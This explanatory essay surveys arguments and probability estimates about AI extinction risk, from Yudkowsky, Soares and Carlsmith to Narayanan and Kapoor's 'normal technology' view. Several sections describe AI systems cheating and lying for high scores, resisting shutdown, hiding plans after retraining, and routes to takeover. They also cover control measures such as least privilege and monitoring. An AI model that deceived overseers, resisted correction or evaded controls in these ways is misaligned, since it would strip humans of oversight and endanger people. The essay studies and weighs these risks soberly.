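Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a reliable theory from which to calculate the chance of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a calculation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue from general features of AI that people would lose control of a superhuman system and that everyone would then die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents this as the one easy prediction they see in a field that is otherwise hard to foresee. The argument has five main premises:

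1. Developers grow an AI system by training it and don't design its parts.
2. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
3. A superhuman system would seek resources and resist correction.
4. Such a system could defeat humanity.
5. People would get no second try.

All this applies only if someone builds superintelligence by methods like today's. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, gives the case for thinking that possible. Nothing in physics requires machines to stay less intelligent than brains, and physics allowed aeroplanes and nuclear weapons that had once seemed out of reach. Collier complains in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises. Soares explained much of the reasoning in an earlier written debate with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking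 AI an existential risk?”*

### Grown, not designed

A programmer who writes payroll software chooses every rule in it, and if it pays someone twice, the programmer can look for the faulty line. A language model's behavior depends instead on billions of numbers. Training adjusts them to make the right continuation of a text slightly more probable, and after enough repetitions the model can translate a letter. But nobody chose the numbers, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by reading them.

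But people can grow something and still have a lot of influence over how it turns out, as dog breeders do. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes this point about a popular comparison between humans facing superhuman AI and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI. Researchers can also adjust some of what goes on inside a model. In 2024, for example, Anthropic strengthened a pattern inside Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

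Soares thinks this kind of knowledge falls far short of what safety requires. He writes that making a system defer to humans "all the way down" would take a mastery of its internals that researchers are nowhere near having. Finding the concept of a bridge inside a model is certainly easier than proving that the model has no hidden aim. Few people dispute that developers grow AI, so the dispute about danger is mostly over the later premises.

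### Goals that training leaves behind

Soares's favourite evidence for the second premise is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had surviving children, but it gave them a desire for sex, which usually led to children. Condoms later let people satisfy that desire without having children. Similarly, an AI system might learn to pursue something that only coincided with high scores in training, and the difference might not show until its circumstances changed.

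Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, sees something similar in current systems. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

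Carlsmith replied to Soares that evolution wasn't trying to avoid the problem, whereas a trainer can watch for unwanted goals and design exercises to expose them, so perhaps AI systems will simply do what people train them to do. Soares compared this to a programmer hoping that the code has no bugs. He doesn't think alignment is uniquely difficult, but he thinks it is too difficult to finish between when the first team has a dangerous system and when somebody deploys one. Carlsmith expects years of useful work with weaker agents before then.

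A reader who commented on their exchange, and was himself worried about AI, saw intuitions, toy models and analogies for the second premise but no decisive argument. He concluded that nobody should be more than 95% sure of it. This seems right as long as people disagree about how to interpret systems that don't exist yet.

Unintended goals also aren't necessarily deadly. A tutoring system that puts too much weight on pleasing pupils has the wrong goal, but the only result might be bad essays. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists, as a separate step in the argument, the claim that the outcomes such systems pursue would be about as bad as an empty universe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain why an ordinary mistake about goals would lead to disaster, and instrumental convergence is supposed to be the explanation.

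### Whether a machine needs wants

Many people reject the third premise at once because they think a machine can't want anything. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, used to be one of them. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which remains unreleased. His main argument was that AI couldn't want to kill us unless it had wants, and it wasn't clear that it would have any.

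In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers now places such arguments in the bottom layer of the debate, which consists of the arguments that come to mind when someone first thinks about the subject. The next layer consists of the standard replies, the one after that of replies to those, and so on. Gowers finds it disheartening when someone who denies climate change repeats a bottom-layer argument that a quick search would answer, and he realised that he had been doing much the same about AI.

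TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives the simplest form of the objection that machines have no wants. The article says AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and can't decide anything. The usual reply uses a chess program as an example. Stockfish, one of the strongest, will take an undefended queen whether or not it "wants" to win, a question Yudkowsky and Soares say is "between you and your dictionary".

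The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* takes the objection further by arguing that whether a system really wants something affects what it will do. Stockfish supports this side better than Yudkowsky and Soares might like. It defends its king with great skill but does nothing to stop a person from closing the program, so its "wanting", if we call it that, doesn't extend beyond the board.

Carlsmith made this point more precisely in the debate with Soares. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter but doesn't do everything else that would help it survive, and an AI that plans well in the computer game StarCraft doesn't make plans outside the game. Powerful AI might consist of systems like these, whose planning is too limited or too rigid for them to discover that power would be useful.

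Soares doubts that such systems could do the most valuable work. To design a machine that works in the real world, a system has to focus on the few facts that affect whether the machine will work, and Soares already counts that as planning towards an objective. He concedes that if a rigid system could do this work, building one would be the best way anyone knows to save the world.

So Gowers's original objection fails, since a system can pursue a goal skilfully whether or not it has feelings. But it is still an open question whether useful AI needs goals that extend beyond a single task. The economic pressure Gwern described is a reason to expect developers to build systems with broad tasks, though a broad task can still have limits.

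Until recently, Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. He had avoided Yudkowsky and Soares's book for fear that reading it would give him moral responsibilities, but when a colleague gave him a copy, he read it within a day and found it better than he had expected. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he wants more people to take the problem seriously. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

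### Testing instrumental convergence

Researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. Alex Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a robot can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among nine others. If nothing about its goal favours any of the ten outcomes in advance, each is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. Nine times out of ten, that outcome requires staying on. With N outcomes available to a robot that stays on, the probability is

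N / (N + 1)

which approaches 100% as N grows. The robot doesn't value survival in itself. It avoids shutdown because shutdown removes most of its options.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to results of this kind, including a 2015 result that Soares co-wrote. Even the simplified example has obvious weaknesses. Developers don't pick goals at random, and if they reward a robot for accepting shutdown, the ten outcomes are no longer equally likely to rank first. Showing that a robot would stay switched on is also far from showing that it would overthrow humanity.

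A system might seek some power without seeking all of it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries want power but don't usually destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. AI systems could likewise care a little about us. Carlsmith considers a related suggestion, that AI systems might cooperate for strategic reasons, and says it would be unwise to rely on this once they are much stronger than people, who could then do little to resist them.

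Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a system kinder, either. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to *lose* at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that it should win. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, objects that an agent needn't calculate consequences, since it could follow Kant's rule never to treat people merely as means. Such an agent is possible, but someone would still have to train that rule into it, which brings back the problem with the second premise.

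Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect systems with open-ended goals to resist shutdown to some degree, but it doesn't show how far they would go. Turner doesn't treat his theorem as proof of doom. He put his p(doom) at 25% in August 2026, in an interview that Shapira published as *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected.

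### Whether it could defeat us

Carlsmith supports the fourth premise by arguing that the differences between brains and computers could eventually let machines far exceed us at planning, research and persuasion. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles, about ten million times as many. Software is also easy to copy and doesn't get tired.

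Soares adds that such a system wouldn't need its own robots at first. With an internet connection, it could earn money anonymously and hire people for physical work without meeting them. He thinks the only real obstacle to overwhelming weapons is thinking well enough to design them. His main example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls this the weakest part of the argument. It accepts that AI will solve long-standing problems, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate how much AI will change the world and underestimate how easily people will keep control. People who expect AI to spread as gradually as earlier technologies tend to agree.

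The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argues that a system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people in the same sense. This answers Pinker's objection about the word "intelligence" but not his point about experiments, because even a mind that thinks ten million times faster than ours still has to wait for cells to grow in a dish.

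Carlsmith pressed Soares on how an AI would take over without the exotic weapons. He finds it much harder to explain how one could do so through persuasion, economic success or seizing ordinary weapons, especially if it can't hack whatever it likes. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, new biology, microscopic machines, direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered physics are easily enough. Some of these may be possible, but an appeal to undiscovered physics can't be checked and shouldn't make anyone much more confident that an AI could take over.

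They also disagreed about how suddenly the danger would appear. Soares argued that someone who gets 90% of the way to understanding how a microscopic machine would work can't build one that is 90% as effective. Carlsmith wasn't sure, because aeroplanes first flew short distances and took years to cross the Atlantic, and other technologies might also improve gradually. He found another of Soares's examples more convincing. Soares said he could do a great deal with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI crosses a similar gap quickly, people will have less time to prepare.

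### No second try

As Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people may get only one attempt at alignment, though they don't think it is impossible. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to study what went wrong.

People can test weaker systems first, but a weak system might behave well only because rebellion would fail. A stronger one with the same goals could act differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related condition for this kind of disaster, that some systems can detect whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith accepts that such a system might behave well long after its release and turn on people only when its chances improved.

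Whether early warnings help depends on how people respond. Soares imagines a company that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. In his scenario, others warn that the retraining may only have taught the AI to hide its plans, but the company goes ahead anyway. He expects the final months to resemble *Catch-22*, in which everyone bungles, rather than *Saving Private Ryan*, and cites the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence.

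Carlsmith thinks the head of an AI company who saw such plans would react far more strongly, but might not react that way to subtler signs. Public fear of unfamiliar technology can also help, as when small accidents led to strict rules for nuclear power. People can observe at least part of the answer to this question, because AI agents have begun to show warning signs in 2026.

### Many routes to extinction

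Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which weapon an AI would use, and Scott Alexander has said much the same about his own worries. Critics reasonably ask for at least one story of how everybody dies. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives five. Tsimerman is the mathematician whose decision to leave research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 prompted Gowers's essay.

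To classify an extinction, they first ask whether anyone, human or machine, intended to kill. If nobody did, the extinction is unintentional. Otherwise, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, a smaller group of individuals, or the AI itself. Every case fits at least one of these five categories, and a case that fits several goes into the first one on the list. Someone who means to kill only part of humanity but ends up killing nearly everyone counts as having intended to kill, just as someone who tries to murder one person but kills a bystander is guilty of murder.

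In the unintentional case, robots gradually do nearly all the work, gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels for machines then become more profitable than farms, and most people starve. The three cases in which humans kill deliberately involve a war that escalates automatically, a company fighting a government, and people who want humanity to end.

Only the last case resembles the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it begins in a world that has tried to keep AI a tool. A strong taboo stops general-purpose AI from affecting anyone without their consent, so it mostly suggests actions for people to approve, and they come to approve them without scrutiny. Narrower systems act freely because everybody assumes they have no goals, but some have picked up, by imitating humans, a desire to survive.

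An argument with several routes can hold even if any one of them fails. If each of the five routes had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. But Critch and Tsimerman don't give probabilities, and a complete list of categories doesn't show that anything in them is likely. Someone who assigns a few percent to every imaginable disaster can reach an alarming total without evidence for any of them.

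The stories are also only about killing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and points out that humanity wouldn't be extinct if a small group survived. The best-known calculation of the risk is about disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's six factors

Carlsmith made that calculation in 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. He then gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming that all the previous claims were true.

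The last two columns of the table, which don't come from Carlsmith, show what happens if someone is a little more hopeful or more worried than he was.

| Claim | Carlsmith | More hopeful | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 50% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 65% |
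| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 45% | 85% |
| This grows until almost everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% | 30% |

Carlsmith's own column multiplies out to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Lowering five of the numbers by 10 to 20 points each is enough to bring the total down to 1%. Reaching 30% takes somewhat larger changes, of 15 to 30 points. No single answer in either column is extreme, so people who disagree only moderately about each step can end up with totals that differ by a factor of thirty.

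Carlsmith set the figure for incentives at 80% because the world might instead run on specialised systems like Drexler's services. He found the difficulty of building safe systems the hardest to judge, because testing should reveal many problems but some systems may conceal them. He gave serious damage 65% because he doubted that countries would coordinate and that every company would be careful. He gave the next step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

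He had little confidence in the result. His central estimate varied from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also suggested adding a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six claims. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%.

Faster AI progress can explain only part of a rise like that. Someone who is now sure that people can build such systems by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, but that raises the product only to 7.9%. To go above 10%, they must also become more worried about what happens once the systems exist.

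### Splitting an argument into steps

Critics suspect that multiplying six probabilities makes catastrophe look less likely than it is, because the product of numbers below 100% is always smaller than any of them. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to appear reasonable avoid answers near 0% or 100%. If they answer 50% at every step, the result is 12.5% for a three-step argument and 1.6% for a six-step one, whatever the subject.

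The mathematics of conditional probability isn't at fault. The danger is that people may not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI carelessly. Three things must go wrong for a disaster, and each has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance, which suggests a total of 12.5%. But once the first thing has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance. If both go wrong, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is

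0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

or nearly three times as high.

Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried a version with only three steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in six. He also argues that some arguments do have many steps, and that splitting them up shows why their conclusions are unlikely. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them.

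Soares suggested splitting up the probability of survival instead. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% risk. He said these weren't his own numbers, but his example illustrates the same choice of starting point that Teshi noticed among the forecasters. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

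People may also be biased in the opposite direction. Farnam Street quotes Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of one and don't lower it enough. This mainly affects people who guess the total directly, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to correct it. So splitting an argument into steps can make an estimate too low or keep it from being too high. It helps to do the calculation for both catastrophe and survival. The two totals needn't add up to 100%, because some futures fit neither list of steps. If they add up to far less, either the lists leave out a lot or some of the probabilities are too low.

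### Near certainty, or 10% to 50%

Soares also put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-step version:

| Claim, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three are true | 5% | 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and the three rows contribute factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75. The two therefore disagree most about whether people could still prevent catastrophe once dangerous systems were in use, and much less about when AI will arrive.

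Carlsmith said he had no single big objection. He gives some weight to alignment being easy, to slow progress, to people responding sensibly, and to overwhelming weapons being hard to invent. He also thinks the picture of AI as a rational agent may be confused in some way that nobody has noticed. Soares gives each of these little weight. If there were five independent ways to avoid catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of working, the risk would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. With a 2% chance each, it would be 90%.

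Allowing for the argument itself to be wrong makes a large difference too. Someone might think that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the risk is 95%, and that otherwise it is 10%. If that person gives them a 40% chance of being right, the overall risk is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 10% = 44%

A person can therefore find the argument fairly persuasive and still end up with a probability below 50%. Carlsmith is also cautious because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He suspects that this distorts his judgment in ways he can't easily correct.

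Some of the remaining gap arises because the estimates assume different conditions. The book's claim assumes superintelligence, which many estimates don't. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, about the same as his 2023 estimate for a world that made no effort to prevent a takeover. He hopes people will do better, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

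Hubinger put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade above 10%, an estimate Hinton called "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Astral Codex Ten's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that they and the more moderate people in AI safety all honestly believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity. Soares does not think the outcome is fixed. When Carlsmith asked him how his estimates would change if AGI arrived only after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

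## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton think that people have decades to adapt to AI and can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They set out this view in April 2025 in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, later took the essay's title as its name.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal. The paper treats AI as a tool and rejects the idea that it is an agent that determines its own future. In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, conceded in their newsletter of the same name that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

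"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, but doesn't claim to know what comes after that. It gives the example of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. So the essay doesn't promise that AI will never endanger humanity, and it gives no probabilities.

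### Why adoption takes time

The essay distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides use programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals began making simple apps for themselves.

Where mistakes are dangerous, this process can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool from the health software company Epic shows why hospitals have reason to be slow. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases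 in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improves its score on old records but doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the infection.

In safer kinds of work, AI adoption can grow only as fast as people change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More Americans use chatbots now, but the share of people who use them is a poor measure of how much their work has changed.

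In his interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Yascha Mounk recalls someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. Nine years later, California's housing crisis was as bad as ever. But Mounk also wonders whether a change on the scale of electricity should be called normal. Narayanan replies mainly that changes that take decades leave people time to shape them.

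### Capability and power

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent system to be able to defeat humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" conflates what a system can do with how much power it has. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that humans owe their power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. On this view, a highly intelligent system would still have to get past human defenses, which people can strengthen with AI of their own.

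They would therefore limit what AI systems can access, using methods that engineers already know. Under "least privilege", for example, a program gets only the access its task requires. The train-booking agent could have a payment card with a €200 limit and no access to its owner's email. Other methods include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and mathematical proofs that software does what it should. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, stock markets introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

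The main advantage of these methods is that they don't depend on giving AI the right goals. But they only work if people keep using them when they are inconvenient. If Gwern is right about competition, a firm whose agent keeps reaching its spending limit will be tempted to raise the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety precautions, often required by law, already slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences.

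### Resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people who want to do harm don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought the dangers of AI might justify government bans on releasing some models.

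They object that such bans rely on a single barrier. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would use any months that restrictions gained to build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

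Their best example is from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found far more flaws than a person could. Attackers could download them too, but fuzzers became mainly a tool for defence because defenders had better access to their own systems. The example is less reassuring for a small hospital with nobody to repair the flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

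This plan's weakness is that it needs competent governments. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from the autumn of 2026, describes how badly governments prepared for pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that restricting a few AI companies is tempting because it takes far fewer decisions. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, but anyone who thinks the danger is close may doubt that there is time.

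### The evidence of 2026

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Thompson noted in the spring of 2026 that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. *At a glance* lists two of their later essays that support the same view. In June they argued that AI hadn't replaced software engineers and wouldn't, and in August they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

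AI's capabilities have advanced much faster than its adoption. A system that solves one of the Millennium Prize Problems doesn't refute a theory about adoption, because the theory allows invention to outpace use. But the theory now depends more on slow adoption and ordinary controls, which have to contain far more capable systems.

Agents are a more direct problem for the theory. Microsoft says businesses already let agents act without a human approving every step, which isn't how the essay predicted people would treat risky systems. The agents that broke into other computers that summer also got past ordinary security. Those responsible may simply have failed to apply least privilege, as a defender of the theory could argue, but the theory also depends on people applying it in practice.

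Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some of this. They think Amodei's warning that swarms of agents could take over the whole internet is hyperbolic in its wording but not obviously impossible, and that it deserves study. Before AI was part of the problem, Narayanan was already teaching students about cascading failures that might take down the internet for a long period. He and Kapoor say AI amplifies existing dangers. They reject the theory that company leaders are only pretending to worry about extinction, but they believe the leaders' warnings are wrong and bad for AI safety.

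*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay arguing AI is a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain some of the essay's readership, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### LeCun's reasons

LeCun reaches a very low estimate for different reasons. In 2023 he said that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human nature onto machines. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. He added that people won't build a design if they find it isn't safe.

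Growiec and Prettner use this last idea to illustrate how someone might arrive at 0.01%. They suppose a 50% chance of transformative AI, a 1% chance that it then takes over, a 1% chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, and a 1% chance that good goals go wrong later. The total is

0.50 × 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01%

These numbers are theirs, not LeCun's. Someone who accepted the other numbers but thought a takeover was certain once the technology existed would get about 1%, a hundred times their estimate.

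The turbojet comparison is a fair answer to people who think nobody could ever make such AI safe, but it is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will build an unsafe version. Engineers learned to make jet engines safe partly from engines that failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that many heads of AI companies have a high p(doom) and keep racing anyway.

### From 50% to 2.76%

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worked out another low estimate in June 2025, after debating Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*. Shapira puts the chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. He had drawn up eleven claims and argued that anyone who rejects his view must accept at least one of them. The contributor gave most of them a probability, including:

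- AGI isn't coming by 2040: 15%
- intelligence brings moral goodness: 30%
- people would stop a misaligned AGI in time: 20%
- the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe: 50%
- people can align superintelligence if it isn't aligned by default: 20%

Three others, such as the claim that AI can't be a physical threat, got 1% each. If doom required all eight claims to be false, its probability would be about 18%. The contributor's flow chart gives 30.63%, presumably because it also allows for disaster after people have solved alignment. So far the two debaters don't differ much, especially since one was thinking of 2040 and the other of a lifetime.

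Nearly all the difference comes from what the contributor did next, which was to lower the estimate three times because of other evidence.

| Reason for the adjustment | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 30.63% |
| Earlier predictions of doom have all failed | 0.75 | 22.97% |
| Superforecasters think the risk is tiny | 0.2 | 4.59% |
| AI developers and officials don't seem alarmed | 0.6 | 2.76% |

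The arguments about AI therefore account for a fall from 50% to 31%, and deference to history and other people accounts for the much larger fall from 31% to 3%. The contributor also makes an arithmetic slip by multiplying the probability by what the contributor calls Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds. The starting odds are 0.3063 to 0.6937, or about 0.44. Multiplying them by all three factors gives odds of 0.04, or a probability of 3.8%.

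The evidence for the adjustments is weaker than the arithmetic. The superforecasters' 0.12% comes from the eight-week debate, whose organisers chose those participants for their scepticism. For the developer adjustment, the contributor could name only Amodei as a company head who regularly talked about the danger, and that was no longer true by the autumn of 2026. Without the developer adjustment, the correct calculation gives 6.2%, and without the superforecasters as well it gives 25%. The follow-up post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, gives a figure more than six times the original, so two decimal places are clearly too precise for these estimates.

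### The case against p(doom)

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates like this one. When they reissued it in the autumn of 2026, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They say that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI risk because most published probabilities come from a tested method, so a number looks better supported than a worry.

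They see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count past cases. Researchers have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the closest equivalent is an attempt to predict AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

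The remaining option is to trust a forecaster with a good record. The trouble is that ordinary records hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one of them never answers below 1%. That person calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% event, which is 10,000 times too high. If the two forecast different sets of events, and every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is very roughly

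1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

where ε is the lowest answer the cautious forecaster gives. This is for the logarithmic score, which rewards people according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion. Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the fault to matter, and luck on all the others hides it.

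The example makes the two people harder to tell apart than they have to be. In a tournament, both could answer the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%. Most of the luck would then cancel out, and roughly a thousand answers would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. But this wouldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods is also good at forecasting the end of humanity, so the problem of finding comparable cases would remain.

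Without a method for estimating the risk, forecasters give widely varying estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that wording the questions differently might also have changed the estimates. They don't test this, but the huge drop in the public's estimates after Karger and colleagues gave examples of rare events supports the idea.

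Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that errors in estimates of AI risk lean towards alarm. People who think AI could change everything are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. There is also bias in the other direction, as critics of the tournament's superforecasters would say, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss it. They think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others, because a democratic government shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

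Listeners also don't always interpret a forecast as the forecaster meant it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a p(doom) about a thousandth as high.

### What the numbers are for

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging these estimates. Some forecasts help with decisions, but others are small talk, or a way to get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless if it leaves out what people need to know. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments could agree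 on a p(doom) of 5% without knowing whether to guard against terrorists, careless companies or disobedient machines.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who works on AI ethics at Oxford and wrote the book *Prophecy*, worries about how such forecasts affect people. She told The Irish Times that fear can paralyse people or make them hand more power to those who promise safety. She also thinks the executives who take the decisions are gambling mainly with other people's lives, as bankers did before 2008. She argues that the estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless". Yet she still makes a judgement about probability when she writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more alarmed forecasters.

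### Deciding without a number

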